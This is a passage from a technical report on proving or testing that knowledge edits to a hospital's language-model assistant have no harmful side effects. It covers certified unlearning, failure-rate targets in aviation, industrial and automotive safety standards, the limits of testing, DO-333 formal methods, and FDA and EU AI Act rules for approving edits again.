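and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. In their experiments ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001. An outcome that has a 1% chance for the reference model then has at most a 2.72% chance for the unlearned one.

The simplest way to meet the definition is to drown out the difference with noise. The supplier shrinks the list of weights, if necessary, to a maximum length C. Any two such lists are at most 2C apart, whatever data produced them. The supplier then adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with variance

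σ² = 8C² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

For the values above, σ is about 9.7C, so the noise on each weight is typically several times larger than the length of the entire list. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise as a whole is about 1,400 times as long as the list, which destroys nearly everything the network had learned.

Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many training steps. Each step uses only the data that the supplier may keep, limits the size of the update, and adds a smaller amount of noise. Models that started from different weights become harder to tell apart with every step. In one version, T steps meet the definition if the noise in each has variance

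σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where C₀ limits the length of the initial weights, C₁ limits the gradient, and γ is the step size. With the best T, the variance is proportional to γC₀C₁ instead of C₀², so small steps need much less noise. The supplier can then fine-tune the model without noise. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it does not use the deleted data.

Earlier methods required the training loss to be convex or smooth, which excluded most neural networks in practice. The new proof does not need either assumption. Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with about 4,000 weights and an image classifier with 20,000. In each test, they deleted a random 10% of the training data. The table shows how many passes through the data the image classifier needed to reach a given accuracy.

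| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning (gradient limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

In one run, the noisy phase reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model recovered quickly and overtook retraining after about one pass, which suggests some useful information had survived. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) is about avoiding this collapse.

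Koloskova and colleagues also tested a larger image network, ResNet-18. They froze its main part, which had been trained on public data, and applied unlearning only to a three-layer classifier on top. On a task with 100 classes, this took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 passes for retraining. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows, which matters for language models because they have billions of weights.

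### Why unlearning does not limit side effects

A procedure that replaced every weight with random noise would satisfy the definition with ε and δ both zero, because its output would contain no trace of the deleted data, but the model would be useless. The definition also does not specify the reference model. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a model trained without the deleted data and then put through the same noisy procedure, so the reference can be as damaged as the unlearned model.

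Deleting data does not reliably remove what the model learned from it. If the supplier deletes one document that gives the old maximum dose of 4 grams, a model retrained on the remaining documents may still give that figure, because other documents contain it. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their goal from removing a whole topic, such as Harry Potter, for which other methods exist but without formal guarantees. As Uddin and colleagues put it, certified unlearning certifies a process, not the behaviour of the resulting model.

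Under the definition, if a reference model violates the hospital's specification with probability q, the unlearned model does so with probability at most e^ε q + δ. With q = 0.1% and the parameters above, that is about 0.27%. These probabilities are over the noise, so the supplier would have to produce many reference models to estimate q, which would take far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Running the unlearned model on 46,050 of the ward's requests would take much less computation, and it would test the model that the nurses will use.

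## What safety standards accept as proof and what failure rates they require

The hospital set its own limit of one worse answer in 10,000 requests. Published standards for aviation, industrial control and cars limit dangerous failures, usually per hour of operation, and a supplier can convert an edited model's bounds into the same unit. Their limits work best for hardware, because nobody has found a practical way to show that complex software meets the strictest of them. For software, the standards regulate how developers build and check it. Since 2011, the main aviation standard has let developers replace some tests with proofs.

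### Targets per hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures of large aircraft by their effects, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the highest acceptable average rate for each class.

| Class | Effect on passengers and others | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
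| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, and it applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the number to an objective of fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from faults in aircraft systems, down from about four. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 potential failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

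An edit that changes the dose a model gives changes it for every nurse who asks, so a single fault could kill several patients. The FAA classifies a failure that causes two or more deaths as catastrophic. A wrong dose that killed only one patient would resemble a failure the FAA classifies as hazardous.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and with rare exceptions it does not accept an argument that the failure is too unlikely to matter. By that standard, the ward assistant would need an independent safeguard, such as conventional software that blocks any dose above the formulary's maximum. Under the FAA's guidance, if an undetected failure disables one of two such layers at most 1/1,000 of the time, the other may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This assumes that the two fail independently.

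The nurse is also a safeguard, but one that is hard to quantify. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It accepts that a crew will deal with a failure if the warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. A nurse gets no such warning when a fluent answer contains a wrong dose.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires fewer than 10⁻⁸. Systems that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, have targets per demand instead. At 100 requests an hour, the ward assistant would have an hourly target.

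ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. The level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. At ASIL D, the rate at which random hardware failures violate a safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷, which is also the recommended value for ASIL B.

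The ISO 26262 figures are for random hardware failures, so they do not apply to the side effects of an edit. They could apply to a memory fault that flips the sign of a stored weight, the kind of change that Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates cover. But ASIL D requires at least 99% of the relevant hardware failures, weighted by rate, to be harmless on their own or covered by a safety mechanism, and the certificates for GPT-2 covered about 0.13% of the signs in its output head.

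### From requests to hours

The usual way to connect a failure rate per input with one per hour appears in Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

When p is small, the failure rate per hour is about K × p. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight at 10⁻⁹, it must fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of those inputs. The ward assistant receives far fewer inputs, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes 10⁻¹¹ per request. Related questions often arrive together, which makes the formula for P inaccurate, but the average failure rate is still K × p.

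The best limit that Eamaz and Soltanalian reported for SmolLM2 was 0.121%. Suppose that this limit held for the ward's requests, and that every failure in their test counted as one changed answer. At 100 requests an hour, it would allow 0.121 changed answers an hour, or about 1,060 a year. Most changes would presumably be harmless. To keep dangerous changes below 10⁻⁹ an hour, the supplier would have to show that at most

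10⁻⁹ / 0.121 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁹

of the changes are dangerous, or about one in 121 million. For the hazardous class, the figure would be one in 1.2 million. The hospital's own limit of one worse answer in 10,000 allows 0.01 an hour, so at most one in 10 million of those could be catastrophic and one in 100,000 hazardous.

The certificate for SmolLM2 does not help with this second step, because it counts changed tokens regardless of their meaning. To reach the catastrophic target at 99% confidence, the supplier would have to examine about 560 million changed answers and find no dangerous ones.

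### How far testing can go

The supplier could also test directly for dangerous answers instead of counting changed ones. The zero-failure rule gives the number of requests it would have to test, without finding a dangerous answer, to reach 99% confidence.

| Target | Dangerous answers per hour | Clean requests | Years of the ward's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major failure in aviation, or SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 46 million | 53 |
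| Hazardous failure in aviation, or SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 billion | 5,300 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 46 billion | 53,000 |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 10⁻⁹ | 460 billion | 530,000 |

Butler and Finelli found the same problem in flight software. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

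Predicting a program's failure rate from its improvement as developers remove bugs can still require impractically long testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

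In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that such extrapolations usually assume that every repair works. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much less reliable it can make the system. To be confident that the repaired program is as good as the old one, the developer has to be confident that the repair added no fault. An edit to a language model is a repair in this sense, so even without a failure rate, a sound guarantee on side effects could let the supplier keep relying on the old model's record for the answers the guarantee covers.

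Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no other knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The 46,050 clean requests in the hospital's test correspond to about 460 hours of traffic. If any harmful change counts as a failure, this record gives an even chance that the next 460 hours will also be clean, but only a 5% chance that the next year will be. Without other strong evidence, establishing an even chance of a billion clean hours requires observing a billion clean hours first.

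A good record with earlier edits is only weak evidence that the next edit will succeed. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successful edits, the 21st would still have about a 1 in 22 chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the new edit is similar to the earlier ones.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, because these can be tested much faster than they run. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the ten-hour target falls to 16 days. Faster testing can also help with the ward assistant to some extent. If generating and judging an answer took one second, 100,000 copies could process 460 billion requests in 53 days.

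That is a lot of computing, but not an unimaginable amount. A more basic problem is that the ward produces only 876,000 real requests a year, so almost all the test requests would be synthetic. Something also has to judge every answer. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), in which Littlewood and Strigini return to the debate 20 years on, says that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about whatever decides which outputs are correct then limit confidence. If the ward assistant and an AI judge had the same error about a dose, 460 billion requests would not reveal it.

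### Judging software by how it was developed

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) says that its numerical methods generally do not apply directly to software, because it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain. The 2024 guidance that replaced it calls for "development assurance" when a system is too complex to test exhaustively, meaning planned and documented work to prevent and find errors, with more of it where a failure would do more harm.

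For aircraft software, the usual rulebook is DO-178C. It is not the only route to approval, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it, and a developer who chooses it must satisfy every objective for the software's level. The level depends on the worst failure that the software could cause or contribute to. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, give the number of objectives:

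- Level D, for minor failures, has 26.
- Level C, for major failures, has 62.
- Level B, for hazardous failures, has 69.
- Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71.

The objectives include showing that the code meets its requirements and that every part of the code traces back to a requirement. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B and requires more of the checks to be independent, although its acceptable failure rate is a hundred times lower. Littlewood and colleagues ask how meeting more objectives is supposed to reduce the probability of failure. They suggest that the work increases confidence that the software has no faults.

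Littlewood and Strigini criticise this system because, in their view, the standard demands a very low failure probability that nobody can demonstrate, then accepts an inadequate substitute. They find a similar gap in IEC 61508, whose users have not agreed on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* adds that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

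*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that no deaths had been attributed to software failing to implement its requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. That record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong. Verification can also cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development.

A proof about an edit provides something closer to confidence in fault-freeness than to a failure rate. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, the covered side effects never happen. If it is wrong, they could happen with any frequency. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but the printed correction in REASSURE's example and the conflicting bounds in *EvoEdit* show that the risk of a wrong proof is not negligible.

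### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, is the closest precedent for using a proof to certify an edited model. It covers formal methods, which combine a mathematically precise model of the software with an exhaustive analysis of it. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that DO-333 applies only when a developer replaces some testing with formal analysis, and that the result should be at least as good as the conventional approach. A developer cannot use DO-333 alone, because the FAA treats the supplements to DO-178C as additions to it.

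AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the standard's rule that the method must be sound. A developer therefore has to justify the method as well as its result.

**The assumptions must be known and justified.** A proof about a flight computer may assume that a sensor's reading stays within a certain range. Moy and Ledinot stress that proof depends on such assumptions more than testing does, so the developer has to list them all and give a reason to believe each one.

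**The property must hold for the code that runs.** Engineers usually prove properties of source code, so they must also show that those properties still hold after a compiler translates the code into machine instructions. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper for users of the standard, is about claiming credit for the translated code.

Airbus used "unit proof" on parts of the critical software of the A380, A350 and A400M. For each function, an engineer specifies which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the outputs. The function's C code is produced separately, and a theorem prover then tries to prove that it meets this specification for every allowed input. Airbus also analyses the compiled code, including the effects of the compiler's settings. It still tests how the functions work together, because the higher-level requirements are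 written in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because engineers could rerun the proofs when the software changed.

Dassault-Aviation experimented with formal analysis of flight-control software in units of about 50,000 lines. A few hundred conditions had to hold even when inputs were abnormal. One tool proved about 85% of them by computing ranges of possible values, allowing for floating-point rounding, and theorem provers handled the rest. Computing these ranges is similar to bound propagation in a neural network, but the engineers had designed the software with rules that made the ranges easy to check.

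Developers who use proofs must do more than meet these requirements on method. Under DO-178C, developers who test software measure which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that never ran may do something unintended. Proofs don't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other tasks, which Moy and Ledinot describe. Most of these tasks would be hard to complete for a language model.

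1. *Every requirement has a complete proof, with justified assumptions.* The supplier could do this for a narrow claim.
2. *The requirements specify an output for every input condition.* The hospital's specification does this for doses, but not for most other requests.
3. *No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.* In a transformer, attention lets every earlier token influence the answer. Uddin and colleagues checked a dependence of this kind by comparing two copies of a network, but only for very small ones.
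4. *All the code serves a requirement.* Nobody can trace each of a model's billions of weights to a purpose.

### Qualifying the tools

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. DO-178C requires developers to show that a tool can be trusted if they rely on its output without checking it another way, and DO-330 describes how. The strictest of the five qualification levels, TQL-1, is for a tool that could introduce an error into Level A software, while TQL-5 is for a tool that could only fail to detect an error. A verification tool that replaces other checks on Level A or B software needs TQL-4.

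An edited model could involve both kinds of tool, since the editor could introduce an error when it writes new weights and the verifier could miss one. The supplier could avoid qualifying the editor by verifying all of its output, which is the aim of a certificate for the finished model. The verifier would then need the stronger evidence. The supplier could reduce that work by having the verifier produce a proof that a much smaller program can check, as the proof checker Lean does.

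NASA sponsored a study of how DO-330 would apply to formal-methods tools. The researchers examined threats to soundness in three categories of tool and simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets. An earlier NASA project with Boeing and Rockwell Collins produced worked examples for the DO-333 supplement because developers were expected to need more guidance than it contains. Neural network verifiers would need at least as much scrutiny, since Szász and colleagues made every one they tested give a wrong result.

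### How the guarantees for edits compare

The table applies the three main conditions of DO-333 to the guarantees for edited models. It also includes random testing for comparison, although random testing is not a formal method.

| Guarantee | Is the method sound? | Are the assumptions justified? | Does it hold for the program that runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection (AlphaEdit) | Yes, for one layer's output | No, because real keys leave no exact null space | Supplier can measure the change, but only for keys on file |
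| Repair of listed inputs or polytopes (APRNN) | Yes, for those inputs | Yes, but other inputs are not covered | Needs an allowance for rounding; listed inputs can be rerun |
| Local patch (REASSURE) | Yes, for one specification and a steep enough patch | Not yet, because no one has shown how steep is enough | Needs an allowance for rounding |
| Detector for one prompt (stealth edits) | Yes, as a limit on probability | Doubtful, because ward requests may be unusually similar | Partly; the estimate can use the running model's features |
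| Locally invariant domain | Yes | Only if the protected questions represent the ward's | Needs an allowance for rounding |
| Margins in the output head | Yes | Yes, for the listed texts | Only with the tested cache formats and software |
| Exact solver | Yes | Yes, for very small networks | Yes, if the safety margin exceeds the rounding error |
| Bound propagation | Yes, if the verifier handles its own rounding safely | Yes, for very small disturbances | Needs an allowance for rounding |
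| Linear approximation with a sampled error (Zhang and colleagues) | No | The estimated error may be too low | Not established |
| Certified unlearning | Yes | Yes, if the supplier follows the procedure exactly | Concerns the distribution of weights and sets no requirement on answers |
| Random testing | Not a formal method | Only if future requests resemble the sample | Yes, because the test uses that program |

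The exact solver comes closest to meeting what DO-333 requires, but it ran out of time on a transformer with a width of 16. For larger models, the margin certificates look most promising, but they cover only next-token predictions on listed texts, and the hospital needs correct doses in complete answers.

Null-space projection fails as proof because its assumptions do not hold, although an assessor who checked only the algebra would approve it. A supplier could instead submit the weaker bound from *FedAlphaEdit*, which is sound, but would have to propagate it through all the later layers to learn anything about a dose.

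### Standards for machine learning in late 2026

DO-178C was written for code that people design from requirements. The aviation industry's own analysis found that a learned model breaks the link between requirements and code, because training produces a detailed design that people cannot directly understand or trace to the system's purpose. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Its main product will be a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

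The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only if the model stops learning before it enters service. It also excludes software above Level C, so a learned component could not be used where its failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. An edited model that stays fixed between edits could meet the condition on learning in service. The ward assistant would probably still fall outside the scope, because language models learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text, often followed by reinforcement learning, and because a wrong dose can kill.

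The committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with after its first ballot and planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

In NPA 2025-07, the aviation regulator EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It plans to start with the areas of aviation named in the Act and extend the framework to others later. EASA's earlier *Concept Paper* covers machine learning used to assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves generative AI based on large language models to later issues, so the existing guidance offers no route to approval for a system like the ward assistant.

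In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of artificial intelligence in cars. It supplements ISO 26262 and the related standard on hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera misreading a scene. Developers are to derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its data, and present a structured argument that the component is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard.

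The broader work on industrial safety is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report and contains no binding requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can satisfy existing functional-safety standards. Class II cannot fully satisfy them, but developers can identify properties and methods that make up the difference. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. ISO and IEC then began work on TS 22440, which is meant to turn this approach into requirements.

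By these definitions, a small collision-avoidance network with a proof for every valid input might reach Class II, while the ward assistant would probably be in Class III. The technical report also describes designs in which a conventional component keeps the AI's output within safe limits. For example, the supplier could use the existing standards to develop and verify a program that blocks doses above the formulary's maximum, although this program would not stop the ward assistant from recommending too low a dose.

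## Getting an approved system accepted again after an edit

Suppose the ward assistant has been approved as a medical device, and the supplier then edits one maximum dose. Regulators do not always make the supplier repeat the whole approval process. They may let the supplier plan the change in advance, or ask for new evidence only on what the change could have affected. A guarantee on side effects could help in both cases.

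### Planning edits in advance with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a "predetermined change control plan" for devices that contain AI. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need a new application.

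The guidance is not binding, and it covers only software that legally counts as a medical device. US law excludes some software functions from that definition, so the supplier would first have to establish whether the FDA regulates the ward assistant. The FDA's 2024 edition works through six examples, including a patient monitor and software for ventilator settings, but none of them answers questions in free text.

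A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. In a draft for medical devices in general, the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated" (quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*). "Any correction to the model's knowledge" would be too broad. The supplier could instead describe up to ten edits a year, each using one named method on one named layer to replace the maximum daily dose of a drug already in the formulary.

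The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer should set the pass criteria beforehand. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA's draft also recommends that plans with several modifications include a table linking each modification to the relevant parts of the protocol. The ward assistant's protocol would specify the source of the test requests, the editor's settings, the pass criteria and the procedure for returning to the previous version.

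The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. According to Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), it should also explain how one modification may affect another. This matters for the ward assistant because two edits about the same drug can interfere with each other.

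### A draft criterion for the ward assistant

The supplier could promise to release an edited version only if it passes four tests, all run in the number format and software that the hospital uses:

1. It correctly answers the 25 listed questions about the new dose, the 40 about its consequences and the 300 about the same drug.
2. It states the correct maximum, and no other, for all 20,000 listed questions about other doses.
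3. It still passes the tests for every dose that the supplier corrected earlier under the plan.
4. Two pharmacists compare its answers with those of the first approved version on 84,100 fresh requests, drawn at random from the ward's log. They find at most two answers that are worse in a way that could change treatment.

If a version fails, the supplier draws a new sample for the next attempt, and that attempt counts as another of the year's ten edits. The fourth test supports, at 99% confidence, the hospital's limit of one worse answer in 10,000.

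A proof would add little to the first three tests, because running a list of questions takes little effort. It would save more work in the fourth, but no current method can prove that a change in wording is harmless to a patient. A proof could be more useful in the description of modifications. If the supplier had a locally invariant domain, a set of weight settings proved acceptable in advance, it could define the permitted edits as those that keep the weights inside that set. The protocol would then need only a simple check that the new weights are in the set. For now, such domains cover only small networks and final layers, so they could not replace the ward assistant's tests.

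The plan might also exclude the most urgent edits. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says changes that address safety issues or recalls seem unsuited to a plan. If the old maximum of 4 grams was dangerous, the correction could be such a change, and the supplier should ask the FDA before relying on the plan.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a third-party assessment. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same hospital keeps using it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

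Legal duties also depend on who makes the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that itself edited the ward assistant could therefore take on the supplier's legal duties.

An edit that corrects a dose doesn't change the system's intended purpose. Whether it affects compliance depends largely on its side effects, because the requirements include accuracy and robustness. A guarantee on those side effects could help show that the edit is not a substantial modification.

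A proof that limits an edit's side effects could reduce the work of reassessment if the edit counts as a substantial modification. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules allows a manufacturer to skip tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. A proof that certain answers are exactly the same would fit this rule well. If the proof showed only that the answers changed slightly, the supplier would still have to argue that a slight effect counts as none.

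Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not fit a supplier's monthly edits to a fixed model. But the supplier may not need this exemption, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

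A change planned in advance can still harm other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, a supplier recalibrates a tool that estimates the risk of surgery, and the new version is more accurate for elderly patients. The change follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the tool's risk scores are also used by two other systems, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that warns when patients deteriorate after surgery. The new scores may fall outside the range for which suppliers validated those systems. A similar problem could arise if the hospital fed the ward assistant's answers into its prescribing software, and a certificate for the ward assistant alone would not cover that use.

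In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include quantitative thresholds where feasible, which would give a supplier a specific limit and let it prove or test whether an edit stays within it.

These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The rules for medical AI could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025)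 would revise both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The ward assistant's supplier may have built it on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Act places separate duties on providers of such models, and an editor becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the editor can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

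The threshold applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, and a downstream company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will cross the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

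A knowledge edit comes nowhere near it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. An edit that runs 50 optimisation steps on 1,000 tokens each uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, so the supplier could make 100 million such edits before reaching the threshold.

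The amount of compute used to find a change has little to do with how far its effects spread. Reversing the signs of a million weights takes almost no computation but could ruin a model. Quantization needs little or no training and alters nearly every weight. Gu and colleagues severely impaired LLaMA-1 with a single edit to a few neurons.

Staying below the compute threshold therefore shows only that the supplier has probably not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The edit can still be a substantial modification of the ward assistant, because the test for substantial modification depends on the edit's effects and sets no minimum amount of compute.

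### Change-impact analysis in aviation

Under DO-178C, developers who change aircraft software start with a change-impact analysis. They work out which requirements, code and data the change could affect, then verify those parts again. If a change alters one function that three others call, for example, the engineers might recheck those four and keep the earlier evidence for the rest. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds recommendations to the standard's text on such changes.

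Engineers can avoid retesting all of an aircraft's software after an edit because they divide it into parts with known connections. A language model has no such divisions, because an edit to one layer can affect the input of all the others. Judging by the connections alone, the edit could affect every answer, so the supplier would have to test everything again.

A guarantee on side effects could narrow that conclusion by proving that certain answers stay the same despite the connections. To use the proof in place of tests, the supplier would also have to meet the conditions of DO-333, the supplement on formal methods.

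A supplier would need more than a good record with an editing method to get an edited model accepted again. FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets developers reuse processes from an earlier version of the standard for new software only if they have already used those processes for certified software at the same or a stricter level, and the processes have no known deficiencies. An editing method that damages a model after a few thousand edits would have a known deficiency, even if the supplier planned only ten edits.

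No regulator appears to have accepted a formal bound on an edited neural network in place of re-testing. The closest precedent comes from conventional aircraft software, where developers such as Airbus can rerun their proofs after changing the code.

### Gradual decline through successive approvals

The term "bio-creep" comes from drug research. It describes the gradual decline that can happen over repeated approvals when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same risk for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

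They simulated classifiers that detect a disease and measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. Under this rule, two acceptable updates can together make a classifier worse on both measures. If the first lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

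The researchers compared six approval policies. In one simulation, the developer exploited the loophole for 200 rounds. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version over 50 runs. Specificity was similar.

| Policy | Compares each new version with | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
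|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; it approves no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing; it approves every update | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset approved nearly nine updates during the steady decline and lost about seven points. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation. The first version there was poor, so after the early improvements, a version much worse than the improved ones could still beat the first.

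BAC and BABR did well in both simulations, and both control errors across the whole series of tests. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, set to 15 rounds in the simulations. An approval is bad if the new version would be an unacceptable replacement for at least one previously approved version. Each test uses part of an error allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. BABR gives more allowance to developers whose updates prove to be improvements.

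The stricter policies also approved good versions later, which lowered their average sensitivity when every proposal was a large improvement. Over the whole run, it was 75.3% with BAC, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% with Blind. BAC also failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. It ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the first version, left unchanged, had 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* addresses how to approve updates when the data shift.

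The policies depend only on a model's results, so their logic also applies to edited language models, although the percentages would differ. Feng, Emerson and Simon doubt that an automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### A risk budget for ten edits

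A risk budget sets a limit on the total harm from a series of edits. Suppose each of ten edits may make 0.1% of the ward assistant's answers worse than those of the version before it. If the edits harm different requests, the total after the tenth is

10 × 0.1% = 1%

When each edited system is compared with the version just before it, no more than 0.1% of answers are worse, so every edit passes. Compared with the first approved version, 0.1% of answers are worse after one edit, 0.5% after five and 1% after ten. On the ward, that is a rise from one worse answer every ten hours to one every hour.

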